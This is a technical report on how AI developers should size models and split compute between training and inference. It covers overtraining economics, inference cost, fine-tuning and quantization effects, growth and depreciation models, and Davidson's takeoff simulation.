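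*Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of open models, also estimates that the loss rises slowly as the ratio of tokens to parameters moves away from 20 with training compute fixed. The increase grows with the square of log(ratio/20), so 40 tokens per parameter raises the loss by about 0.3%, and 200 raises it by about 3% (own arithmetic from its formula).

In *Go smol or go home* (2023), Harm de Vries calculated how much extra training compute smaller models need to reach the same loss as a Chinchilla-size model. A model at 75% of the Chinchilla size needs 2.8% more, one at half the size needs 20% more, and one at a quarter needs 188% more. These percentages are the same for every compute budget. The table below shows this report's own calculations of the extra compute, which differ from his by less than a percentage point. It also shows how much use would make each size the best choice,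 based on the condition above.

| Model size, relative to Chinchilla | Training tokens, relative to Chinchilla | Extra training compute | Lifetime tokens at which this size is best, as a multiple of Chinchilla's training tokens | Total compute saved at that level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1× | 0.4% | 0.2× | 0.4% |
| 75% | 1.4× | 3% | 0.8× | 3% |
| 50% | 2.4× | 21% | 4.5× | 22% |
| 39% | 3.8× | 47% | 11× | 38% |
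| 30% | 6.9× | 106% | 33× | 55% |
| 25% | 12× | 189% | 76× | 65% |

Overtraining saves a lot of inference compute at first, but the return on extra training compute falls as the model gets smaller. At 75% of the Chinchilla size, the next 1% of training compute saves about 5% of inference compute. At half the size it saves 1.6%, at 39% it saves 1%, and at 30% it saves 0.6%. The previous section's exchange rate of 0.6 for overtraining was an average over a wide range of model sizes, so it understates the savings from the first reductions in size.

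Educating Silicon, a personal blog, repeated de Vries's calculation after errors in the Chinchilla fit came to light. With the corrected constants, the training compute required rises somewhat faster as the model shrinks. Halving the model's size takes 26% more training compute, and cutting it to 30% of the original size takes 166% more. The correction therefore hardly affects moderate overtraining but makes extreme overtraining noticeably less attractive.

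### What heavy use saves

In one of Sardana and colleagues' main examples, a developer wants a model as good as a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens. The best choice is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.1 times as much data, which uses $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ fewer FLOP over its lifetime, a 17% reduction. Training compute rises by about 16%, from $4.5$ to $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while inference compute falls by 46%, from $5.2$ to $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ (own arithmetic).

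Training a smaller model on more data saves more compute as expected use grows. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model when lifetime use is 10 trillion tokens, the best model has 13.6 billion parameters and is trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of total compute. With light use, there is little to gain. For a 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens, the best replacement has 6 billion parameters and is trained on 18% more data.

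In the 13-billion example, training takes 65% of total compute, compared with 46% for a Chinchilla model serving the same users (own arithmetic). The extra training reduces the compute needed for inference. If demand keeps growing, inference still takes a rising share. Once demand exceeds about 11 times the Chinchilla model's training tokens, inference uses more compute than training, even when the developer chooses the best size.

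### From operations to dollars

A FLOP of inference usually costs more than a FLOP of training, because chips sit partly idle while a model writes. They are busier during training and prompt reading, when they can process many tokens at once. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their peak speed during training and reading, and at 1% during writing. They also assume that inference runs on a cheaper version of the chip, at \$1.10 an hour instead of \$1.50, and that the developer rounds the weights to 8 bits, which doubles the chip's peak speed. Under these assumptions, a FLOP spent writing costs about 18 times as much as a FLOP spent training (own arithmetic).

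Minimising spending instead of compute uses the same method, but with each kind of compute multiplied by its price. The condition for the best size also stays the same if $R$ is the ratio of inference spending to training spending (own arithmetic). But the best choice can differ greatly. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the model that minimises compute, but it costs 36% more than the model that minimises spending. A developer who looked only at FLOP would see no reason to depart from Chinchilla scaling.

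Sardana and colleagues solve both versions of the problem at several levels of demand, with requests that average 70 tokens read and 215 written.

| Target quality and lifetime use | Model that minimises compute | Compute saved | Model that minimises cost | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 7B, 200 billion tokens | 5.4B on 367 billion tokens | 2.6% | 2.9B on 929 billion tokens | 34% |
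| Chinchilla 13B, 1 trillion | 8.3B on 967 billion | 8.5% | 4.3B on 3.1 trillion | 49% |
| Chinchilla 30B, 5 trillion | 16.4B on 3.3 trillion | 16% | 8.6B on 12.1 trillion | 58% |
| Chinchilla 70B, 10 trillion | 41.6B on 7.9 trillion | 12% | 21.5B on 27 trillion | 54% |

The size of these savings depends heavily on the assumption of 1% utilization, which the paper describes as the low end, when a chip serves only a few requests at a time. If utilization while generating text were 10%, the cheapest replacement for the 13-billion-parameter model would have about 7.6 billion parameters instead of 4.3 billion, and the saving would be about 13% instead of 49% (own arithmetic). Heavy use is the reason to overtrain a model, but it also lets the owner process many requests together, which raises utilization and removes some of the benefit. The 36% and the savings above therefore look like upper estimates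 for a busy service, though the direction of the correction is surely right as long as generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

### Shape and waiting time

Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ in how long a user has to wait, mainly because they have different numbers of layers. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, measured differences of up to 3.5 times. The calculations inside one layer can run in parallel, but a network has to run its layers in order, so the wait grows in proportion to their number. In their tests, MiniCPM-1B, which has about a billion parameters, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion.

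Researchers added a term for a model's width-to-depth ratio to the Chinchilla formula, fitted the new formula to small models, and used it to choose designs for billion-parameter models. They trained three of these on the same 30 billion tokens. The deepest had 24 layers and took 3.61 seconds to respond, while the shallowest had 12 wider layers and took 1.96 seconds. Both averaged 52% on the same tests.

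This improvement has almost no downside, but it saves time more than compute, because by the $2N$ rule both models use the same number of operations per token. The measurements come from a single chip that handled one request at a time, so a busy data centre might see a smaller difference. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) finds that loss first falls and then rises as width increases, so a developer can't keep making models wider. The paper finds the same pattern for the balance between a network's attention layers and its other layers.

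Bian and colleagues object on more basic grounds that Sardana and colleagues' method relies on lifetime use, which nobody can measure before training. They suggest setting limits on the model's size, training data and response time, and then minimising the loss within those limits. This works better when the model has to fit on a phone, because the limit on size is obvious. In a data centre, a sensible limit on size depends on expected use, so the developer still seems to need a forecast.

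### Does overtraining keep working?

The Chinchilla formula comes mostly from runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, while the cheapest models in the table above have between 320 and 1,410 (own arithmetic). De Vries doubted that the formula would hold at such high ratios. He proposed a "critical model size" of around 30% of the Chinchilla size, below which it becomes nearly impossible to reach the same loss. Most of these models are at or near that size, so his doubt applies to them.

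Sardana and colleagues tested this with their 47 models, which had between 150 million and 6 billion parameters and ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling at every ratio they tried, and it improved about as much per FLOP at 500 tokens per parameter as at 20. They therefore found no evidence for a critical size.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. De Vries describes his critical size as a region of diminishing returns, and the 30% figure marks roughly where training compute doubles, so an experiment in which the loss keeps falling doesn't contradict him. The formula's hard limit is much lower, at about 10% of the Chinchilla size. Below that, the penalty for having too few parameters is by itself larger than the target allows, and no amount of data can make up for it (own arithmetic with the constants above).

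The experiments tested extreme ratios only on tiny models. The 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, the next size up 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model only 20. So no run tested anything like the 8.6-billion-parameter model with 1,410 tokens per parameter that the researchers' own cost calculation recommends. *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 1 model on about 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 2 70B on almost 30, and Llama 3 70B on over 200. Llama 3 8B had 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This commercial practice gives some reassurance, since Meta presumably wouldn't have continued if the models had stopped improving, but these aren't controlled comparisons.

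The small models kept learning, but more slowly than ordinary fits predict. Sardana and colleagues first fitted the Chinchilla formula to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, then refitted it as they added progressively longer runs, and the curve became flatter each time. A developer who fits the formula only to ordinary runs will therefore expect too much from extra data. The fit to ordinary runs gives about 6% more training compute for halving a model's size, whereas the fit to all the runs gives about 13%. Both figures are calculated here from the paper's rounded constants, and each is measured from that fit's own optimum.

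Both figures are below the 20% that de Vries obtained from the original Chinchilla constants. So the finding is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a developer's own short runs, but it doesn't show that his curve is too optimistic. The exact numbers may also be unreliable, because none of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Bian and colleagues had the same problem. When they left out their few overtrained models, their formula's predictions became much worse, and the Chinchilla formula's became worse than guessing the average loss. Anyone planning to overtrain heavily should probably do some heavily overtrained test runs first.

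### Fine-tuning and compression

Overtraining a model may make it harder to fine-tune (train further on examples of the behaviour developers want) and to quantize (store its weights with fewer bits). Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, and they often quantize it too.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, later versions were always better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored about the same as the version trained on 1.5 trillion, so the second half of the training compute had not improved the fine-tuned model's scores.

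Their explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights the longer it trains. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models with 15 to 90 million parameters, it did more damage to those that had trained for longer. Further training helps at first, but eventually the added fragility outweighs the gains. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point but teaches the model less.

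For OLMo-1B, the turning point came at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had only about 430 tokens per parameter (own arithmetic). If the effect depends on this ratio, the models that Sardana and colleagues recommend are mostly safe, but nobody seems to have established that it does.

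The evidence on quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, is more mixed. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) finds that quantization after training does more harm to models trained on more data, and that beyond some point extra data makes the quantized model worse. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. This finding could undermine the calculations above, which assume that rounding to 8 bits does no damage.

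In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) think the real cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens at a steady learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall. They also trained 160-million-parameter models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and found about the same damage in all of them. When they repeated the earlier paper's experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, the damage grew more slowly with data or didn't grow at all.

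Their account seems more convincing because it separates the effects of data and learning rate, which changed together in the earlier experiments. It also makes overtraining less of a concern, since a developer can change the learning rate schedule or average several versions of the weights, which also reduced the damage. These results concern rounding to 3 or 4 bits, which does much more harm than rounding to 8. The fine-tuning problem is harder to dismiss. Data and learning rate also changed together in its main example, but Springer and colleagues separated them in their small models and the effect remained.

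### Models that will answer each question many times

Sardana and colleagues assume that demand doesn't depend on the model's size. That makes sense if the model answers each question once. If the model can make several attempts, a smaller one can make more of them with the same compute, so the developer has to choose the number of parameters, training tokens, and attempts per question ($k$) together.

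Roberts and colleagues add a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N, D, k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

The loss here measures how likely the model is to get at least one attempt right. Training compute and inference compute per question each have a limit, so the number of attempts, $k$, is the inference limit divided by $2N$, where $N$ is the model's size. Halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. A second version predicts the success rate directly and accounts for some questions being much harder than others. Both versions support the earlier advice to overtrain heavily.

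They then checked the prediction with real models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best model from the ordinary Chinchilla range, which had 455 million. Both models used the same compute for training and for each question, so the small model got about 27 attempts per question and the large one about two (own arithmetic). The small model had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests, although on some of them both kinds scored close to zero.

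Fine-tuning reduced the advantage of overtraining but did not remove it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a fine-tuned model with 149 million parameters scored 56.1%, compared with 29.0% for one with 901 million. The recommended degree of overtraining was a little lower than before fine-tuning, as expected from Springer and colleagues' results.

There are three reasons not to apply these numbers to large commercial models. Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, and they don't include the compute needed to identify the correct one. Their forecasts for large models extend more than five orders of magnitude beyond the training compute of the models they tested. They also set separate limits for training and inference, so their method finds the best design for a given split but doesn't determine what the split should be.

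The formula also assumes that extra attempts help every model by the same amount, which may be wrong. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the success rate rises faster with the number of attempts when the model has had more training compute. A developer planning to make many attempts would then have a reason to spend more compute on training, as well as to train a smaller model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) likewise lets the value of parameters and data change with the number of attempts, although it uses this to predict scores and doesn't look for the design that needs the least compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also argues that heavy inference moves the best design away from Chinchilla's. The direction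 of this shift is fairly well supported, but how far a developer should go at commercial scale is still mostly guesswork.

### When the forecast is wrong or data runs short

Forecasts of demand can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests that demand after ChatGPT's release probably far exceeded providers' expectations. Providers had designed the models of that period to minimise training compute. A developer that trained a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and then faced 10 trillion tokens of use would have needed 39% more compute than with the best design (own arithmetic).

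Overestimating demand tends to waste less compute than underestimating it. Suppose a developer expects 10 trillion tokens and trains the 13.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. If actual use is only 1 trillion tokens, the developer uses 17% more compute than with a perfect forecast. If actual use is 100 trillion, the developer uses 34% more, and because the total is much larger, the wasted FLOP are about 14 times as great. Even then, the model needs less than half the compute that the Chinchilla model would have needed (all figures are this report's own arithmetic). When demand is high, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction is therefore better than no forecast. This weakens Bian and colleagues' objection and suggests that a developer who is unsure should lean towards the smaller model.

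Choosing a smaller model can increase demand. Sardana and colleagues assume that models of equal quality get the same number of requests, but they note that a smaller one may get more because it responds faster. Lower prices would presumably have the same effect. Any increase strengthens the case for the smaller model, although it means total compute use may not fall.

The method also assumes that the developer has as much training text as it wants. Shrinking a model to half its Chinchilla size without losing performance takes 2.4 times as much text, and shrinking it to 30% takes almost seven times as much. This is feasible for models of a few billion parameters but may not be for the largest ones. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would suit a Chinchilla model with 750 billion parameters. Matching that model's performance with one a third of the size would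 take about 80 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

If data is the limit, the developer should use all the suitable text it has and train the smallest model that still reaches the target. A mild shortage reduces the saving only slightly. The 13.6-billion-parameter model needs 4.4 trillion tokens and saves 28%. With only 3 trillion tokens, the developer would have to train a model of about 17.4 billion parameters and would still save 25%. With 1.56 trillion, it would have to train the Chinchilla model and would save nothing (own arithmetic). Repeating the text might help, but Sardana and colleagues never trained their models on the same data twice, so their results don't show how much.

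## Adjusting the split for growth, ageing models and delay

The rule $q = c/(1+c)$ treats training and use as happening in the same period. In practice, a developer trains a model first and then benefits for as long as the model stays useful. Suppose $c = 1$, a company's compute never grows, and its models never go out of date. After ten years of an even split, the company has spent five years' worth of compute on training. It could now stop training and double its output at once, whereas another year of the even split would add only 10% to its trained stock and to later output. For a company that has just started, an even split puts too little compute into training, because the company has no model worth running yet. Epoch AI acknowledges that its rule leaves out time discounting, cheaper compute in the future, and developers' imperfect foresight about demand.

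### An economy that makes its own chips

Epoch AI takes a first step towards including time with a toy economy in which AI workers can manufacture chips. Chips are the only capital good, they never wear out, and the economy reinvests everything it produces. A fixed share $q$ of the chip stock $K$ does training, and the rest runs AI workers who make more chips:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q)\,K\,T^c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK.$$

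The first equation is the earlier output formula, $I \times T^c$, with chips as the output. The second makes training compute accumulate.

Doubling the chips in this economy more than doubles output. In an example from Epoch AI with $c = 1$, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output, because twice as many copies run and each is twice as productive. In general, output rises by a factor of $2^{1+c}$, or about 2.8 when $c$ is 0.5. Doubling the people and machines in a human economy only doubles output, and any further gain has to come from better technology. AI gains more from scale because an improvement from one training run reaches every copy of the model.

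Growth then accelerates because the extra output is more chips. With $c = 1$, $q = 1/2$ and both stocks starting at 1, the first four doublings of the chip stock take 1.05, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units of time, and the stock becomes infinite at time $\pi$, or about 3.14 (own arithmetic). No real economy can do that, so some assumption has to fail first. Epoch AI's informal explanation is that $T$ doubles whenever $K$ doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^c$. This somewhat overstates the acceleration, because training compute builds up from past chips and so lags behind the current stock. Once growth is well under way, each doubling of $K$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{c/(1+c)}$, which is 1.41 instead of 2 at $c = 1$ (own arithmetic), so growth is still faster than exponential.

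*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar result with standard models of research-driven growth. If an economy can add workers by reinvesting its output, as it could with AI, increasing returns generally lead to explosive growth. This remains true when new ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder to find too fast.

Some of the toy economy's assumptions matter much more than others (the calculations in this paragraph are this report's own). If the economy reinvests only a fixed part of its output, growth takes longer to speed up but still does. Wear is a bigger threat. In the example above, the economy recovers and then accelerates if chips wear out at a rate below about 1.2 per unit of time, but at higher rates it runs out of chips before its models become good enough. The assumption that matters most is that doubling the number of AI workers doubles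 output. If output is $T^a \times I^b$, growth accelerates only when $a + b$ is greater than 1. Epoch AI sets $b = 1$, so any benefit from training is enough. With $b = 0.5$, $a$ would have to be above 0.5. Falling prices for AI output, which Epoch AI also sets aside, would weaken growth in much the same way.

Training and inference compute can grow together, so Epoch AI's result requires the exchange rate between them to hold only while $T/I$ stays between two fixed bounds. Epoch AI does expect the gains to end at some level of training compute, beyond which a model stops getting meaningfully better at the task. Increasing returns would therefore last for a limited but unknown number of doublings.

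Epoch AI fixes $q$ and doesn't look for its best value. In the example, a constant training share of one third is slightly better than a half, because the chip stock becomes infinite at time 3.00 instead of 3.14. A share of 10% delays this to 3.5, and 90% delays it to 6.5 (own arithmetic). Too much training is the worse mistake here, because chips that make other chips add to the compute available for later training.

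### The best share when compute grows at a given rate

Most developers buy chips from someone else, so it is also useful to find the best share when compute grows at a rate they don't control. The derivation below is own arithmetic and comes from no source. It assumes that:

- compute $K$ grows at rate $g$, whatever the developer does;
- trained capability $T$ loses value at rate $d$;
- the developer discounts future output at rate $r$;
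- training helps immediately, and chips can switch between training and inference at no cost.

All rates are continuous and annual, so $g = 0.1$ means growth of 10.5% a year. The developer wants to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,(1-q)\,K\,T^c\,dt, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK - d\cdot T.$$

The second equation gives the compute used for training, $qK$, as the growth of the stock plus the replacement of what ages. Substituting this into the integral and integrating by parts gives, apart from a constant that depends on the starting stock,

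$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[K\,T^c - \left(\frac{r}{1+c} + d\right)T^{1+c}\right]dt.$$

The first term in the brackets is the output the developer would get by using all its compute for inference. The second is what the developer gives up to hold the trained stock, which rises with the developer's impatience and with how fast models age. Integration by parts leaves a term at infinity, which vanishes if $r$ is above $(1+c)g$. Otherwise output grows faster than the developer discounts it, and postponing output always looks attractive.

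The developer can now choose the best stock at each moment separately. Setting the derivative of the brackets with respect to $T$ to zero gives

$$T = \frac{cK}{r + (1+c)d}.$$

To keep the stock at this level, training has to add $g \cdot T$ for growth and $d \cdot T$ for ageing. Dividing by $K$ gives the steady training share:

$$q = \frac{c\,(g+d)}{r + (1+c)d}.$$

With $c = 1$, $g = 0.1$, $r = 0.3$ and no ageing, the best stock is 3.3 years of current compute, and training gets one third of the budget. If $d = 0.5$, trained capability loses about 40% of its value in a year. The best stock then falls to 0.77 years of compute, but the training share rises to 46%. Faster ageing makes a large stock less worthwhile, but the developer has to replace a much larger fraction of it every year.

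The steady share is below $c/(1+c)$ when $r$ is above $(1+c)g$. It gets close to that value if models age very quickly, because training then helps almost at once or not at all, as in the one-period rule. If compute doesn't grow and models don't age, the steady share is zero, because the developer trains until it reaches the best stock and then stops.

### Training first, serving later

A developer that starts below the best stock should put all its compute into training until it reaches that stock. This follows from the brackets above, since any time spent below the best stock loses value and the model has no penalty for switching suddenly. With the same numbers and nothing trained at the start, the training-only phase lasts about four years without ageing and one year with $d = 0.5$. A developer that starts above the best stock should only serve users until growth and ageing make more training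 worthwhile (own arithmetic).

Spending early can also help when models go out of date because the world they describe suddenly changes. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) simulates this case. A front-loaded training schedule reduced the average expected loss by up to 71.8% compared with a fixed allocation of the same budget, though the advantage shrank as the budget grew. The best schedule depends on how the times between changes are distributed. If a long quiet spell makes a further quiet spell more likely, it can be best to wait before training.

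Real training also takes time before anyone can use the result. If a model becomes usable $L$ years after the developer spends the compute, the best ratio of training to inference is multiplied by

$$e^{-(r-(1+c)g)L}.$$

For $g = 0.1$, $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, a six-month delay lowers the training share from 46% to 45%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 41% (own arithmetic). Delays of this length seem to matter less than the uncertainty about $c$.

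### What current growth rates imply

Compute at the leading companies is growing far faster than 10% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

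Fourfold growth means $g = 1.39$. If it lasted forever, the formula with $c = 1$ would hold only if the discount rate $r$ were above 2.8, which values next year's output at less than a sixteenth of this year's. But this condition applies only to long-run growth. The best stock depends on today's compute, not on its growth rate, so the formula for $q$ also works during a temporary boom, as long as it gives a share below 100% (own arithmetic).

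Such a boom is probably temporary. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling investment in AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps \$1 trillion in 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, which he says would eventually limit the growth of compute. The example's $g = 0.1$ is at the low end of that range.

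Growth could also settle somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continued, a company with flat spending would buy 49% more compute each year.

The ageing rate is harder to estimate. One guide is software progress, because a rival with better methods can match last year's model with less training compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a faster rate from the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about a threefold annual fall in the cost of running models to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence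 Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

The table shows the best training share for $c = 1$ and $r = 0.3$ (own arithmetic). The columns show the factor by which the value of trained capability falls with each year of ageing. "All" means that the best stock is growing faster than the developer could match even by spending its whole budget on training.

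| Annual growth of compute | No ageing | 2× | 3× | 10× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 33% | 47% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | All | 65% | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 3-fold | All | All | 88% | 69% | 62% |
| 4-fold | All | All | 99.5% | 75% | 65% |

Growth in compute affects the split most. With tenfold ageing, the best training share falls from 75% to 49% when growth slows from fourfold to about 10% a year. If the formula is roughly right, developers should move compute from training to inference as growth slows.

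The ageing rate matters a lot during the boom but hardly at all after it, provided that it is at least twofold a year. This helps, because the evidence on software progress is poor. The exchange rate matters in both periods. With slow growth and tenfold ageing, the training share is 32% when $c$ is 0.5 and 60% when $c$ is 1.5. The discount rate matters mainly for models that last. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 1 lowers the share from 33% to 10% without ageing, but only from 49% to 43% with tenfold ageing (own arithmetic).

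Growth in training runs may also make models age faster. Epoch AI discusses evidence that a few innovations, such as the transformer architecture, save more compute at larger training scales. If so, part of the measured software progress comes from the growth of training runs, and models would age more slowly once that growth slowed. This evidence relies on extrapolating small experiments over five orders of magnitude, so the link is plausible but far from established.

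### Paying for the training

A company can't put all its compute into training for long unless investors will pay for it. Amodei says that a company without revenue couldn't raise money or buy the next year's compute, while one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. He therefore expects training's share to settle between 10% and 90%, and uses 50% as a simplified figure. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times larger, and he thinks the money might be better spent elsewhere.

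If customers have to pay for all the compute, the training share can't exceed the gross margin on inference. When each dollar of inference compute earns $\rho$ dollars of revenue, revenue covers the whole compute bill only if $\rho(1-q)$ is at least 1, so the training share can be at most $1 - 1/\rho$, which is that margin (own arithmetic). In Amodei's illustration, \$50 billion of inference compute supports \$150 billion of revenue, which would allow a training share of up to 67%. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that \$10 of inference capacity could now earn \$50, which would allow up to 80%. But *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated a gross margin of only about 30% for OpenAI's products during GPT-5's time as its leading model. At that margin, revenue couldn't have covered an equal split, let alone the training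 shares in the bottom row of the table.

Companies also have to commit to compute before they know what demand will be. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from \$30 billion to \$105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, and they don't claim to know when that growth will slow. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic bought compute for \$1 trillion of revenue and got \$800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

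Since the same chips can train models or run them, much of the error in a company's demand forecast shows up in its training share. If demand is lower than expected, the company loses money but has spare chips for research, and if demand is higher, it makes more profit but has less compute for research. Amodei says a company can have a target for the split, but demand determines the result. A single year's training share may therefore reflect a forecasting error more than the split the company thinks is best.

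### Separate models and early replacement

The formula treats training as a smooth flow into one stock, but companies release separate models. In the extreme case, a developer trains each new model from scratch while the old one serves users, then replaces the old one completely. The best ratio of training to inference is then $c$ times the delay factor above, with $L$ equal to the time between releases. With slow growth and $c = 1$, a new model every four months gives a training share of 49%, and one every two years gives 45% (own arithmetic). So treating training as smooth doesn't distort the average share much, although a company may use nearly all its chips for training one month and for serving customers the next.

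GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three. They estimate that OpenAI earned about \$2 billion in gross profit over those four months, after spending around \$5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", but they also say that the research behind GPT-5 probably helps with later models. So $d$ should measure how fast the combined value of the trained weights and the lessons from training them declines, which is likely to be slower than the rate at which products are replaced.

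Competition also makes a model age faster for its owner than for society. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, OpenAI could earn less from GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was still just as good at translation. Once compute grows slowly, a company whose models lose most of their value each year should use nearly half its compute for training. A planner who cared about total output, and for whom models kept their value, would use a third.

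Better algorithms could justify a larger training share for the planner too, because they make new training more productive. If they raise the value of a training FLOP at rate $a$ and leave old models as useful as before, the best share is $c(g+a)/(r+a)$, provided $r$ exceeds $(1+c)g + ca$. With $c = 1$, $g = 0.1$, $r = 0.3$ and $a = 0.05$, the best share is 43% (own arithmetic). At today's estimated rates of software progress, the condition on $r$ fails by a wide margin, so this version of the formula applies only if progress slows.

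## Setting the training share by rule in Davidson's takeoff model

The formulas for growth and ageing take the growth of compute as given. During a takeoff, that growth would depend partly on how people had divided compute earlier, because AI workers can design chips, improve algorithms and add to the income that pays for both. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, simulates this for the whole world economy. Davidson sets the training share by a rule, based on guesses about how fast investment could rise, rather than looking for the best share. The simulation follows that rule regardless of how much training turns out to be worth. Epoch AI wrote the code, and *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, describes the website where anyone can change the inputs.

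### How a bigger run automates more tasks

In this model, the training share $q$ is the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the single largest training run. That makes it a much narrower measure than a company's training share. If one company owned a fifth of the world's compute, a global share of 10% would take half its chips (own arithmetic). The effective compute in the largest run is

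$$\text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{world spending on compute} \times q.$$

A larger training run automates a larger fraction of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is that a run of $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that can perform 20% of these tasks, and that $10^{36}$ FLOP would be enough for all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. The "effective FLOP gap" is the difference between the two runs, which is four orders of magnitude.

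The evidence for four OOMs is thin, and Davidson thinks anything from about one to eight is plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests about two. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if the pattern held that far, and a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute. The gap could also be narrow because automating part of a job is awkward, so AI good enough to be worth the trouble may be close to doing the whole job. The gap would be wider than five OOMs if the hardest tasks required training on work that lasts months.

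A pre-publication reviewer of the study objected to some of this evidence. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, progress within one domain, such as Go, shows little about the distance between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for AI. The reviewer would treat comparisons between domains as the best evidence, and would use the largest of the lower bounds instead of averaging them. This seems right, and it points to a gap wider than four orders of magnitude.

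### What changes when investors wake up

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year.

In 2023 Davidson estimated that the share of global compute used in the largest training run could rise by another 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is 10%, the starting share is between 0.001% and 0.01%. He expected the remaining room to shrink to 1 to 2 orders of magnitude by 2030, which implies that the share nearly doubles each year even if nobody recognises AI's economic potential before then. The starting share and the growth rate are this report's calculations from his estimates. The table gives the main rules.

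| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global compute in the largest run | Nearly doubles each year | Doubles or triples each year | About 10% of global compute |
| Spending on the largest run, once its share stops rising | – | Doubles about every 3 years | About 1% of world GDP |
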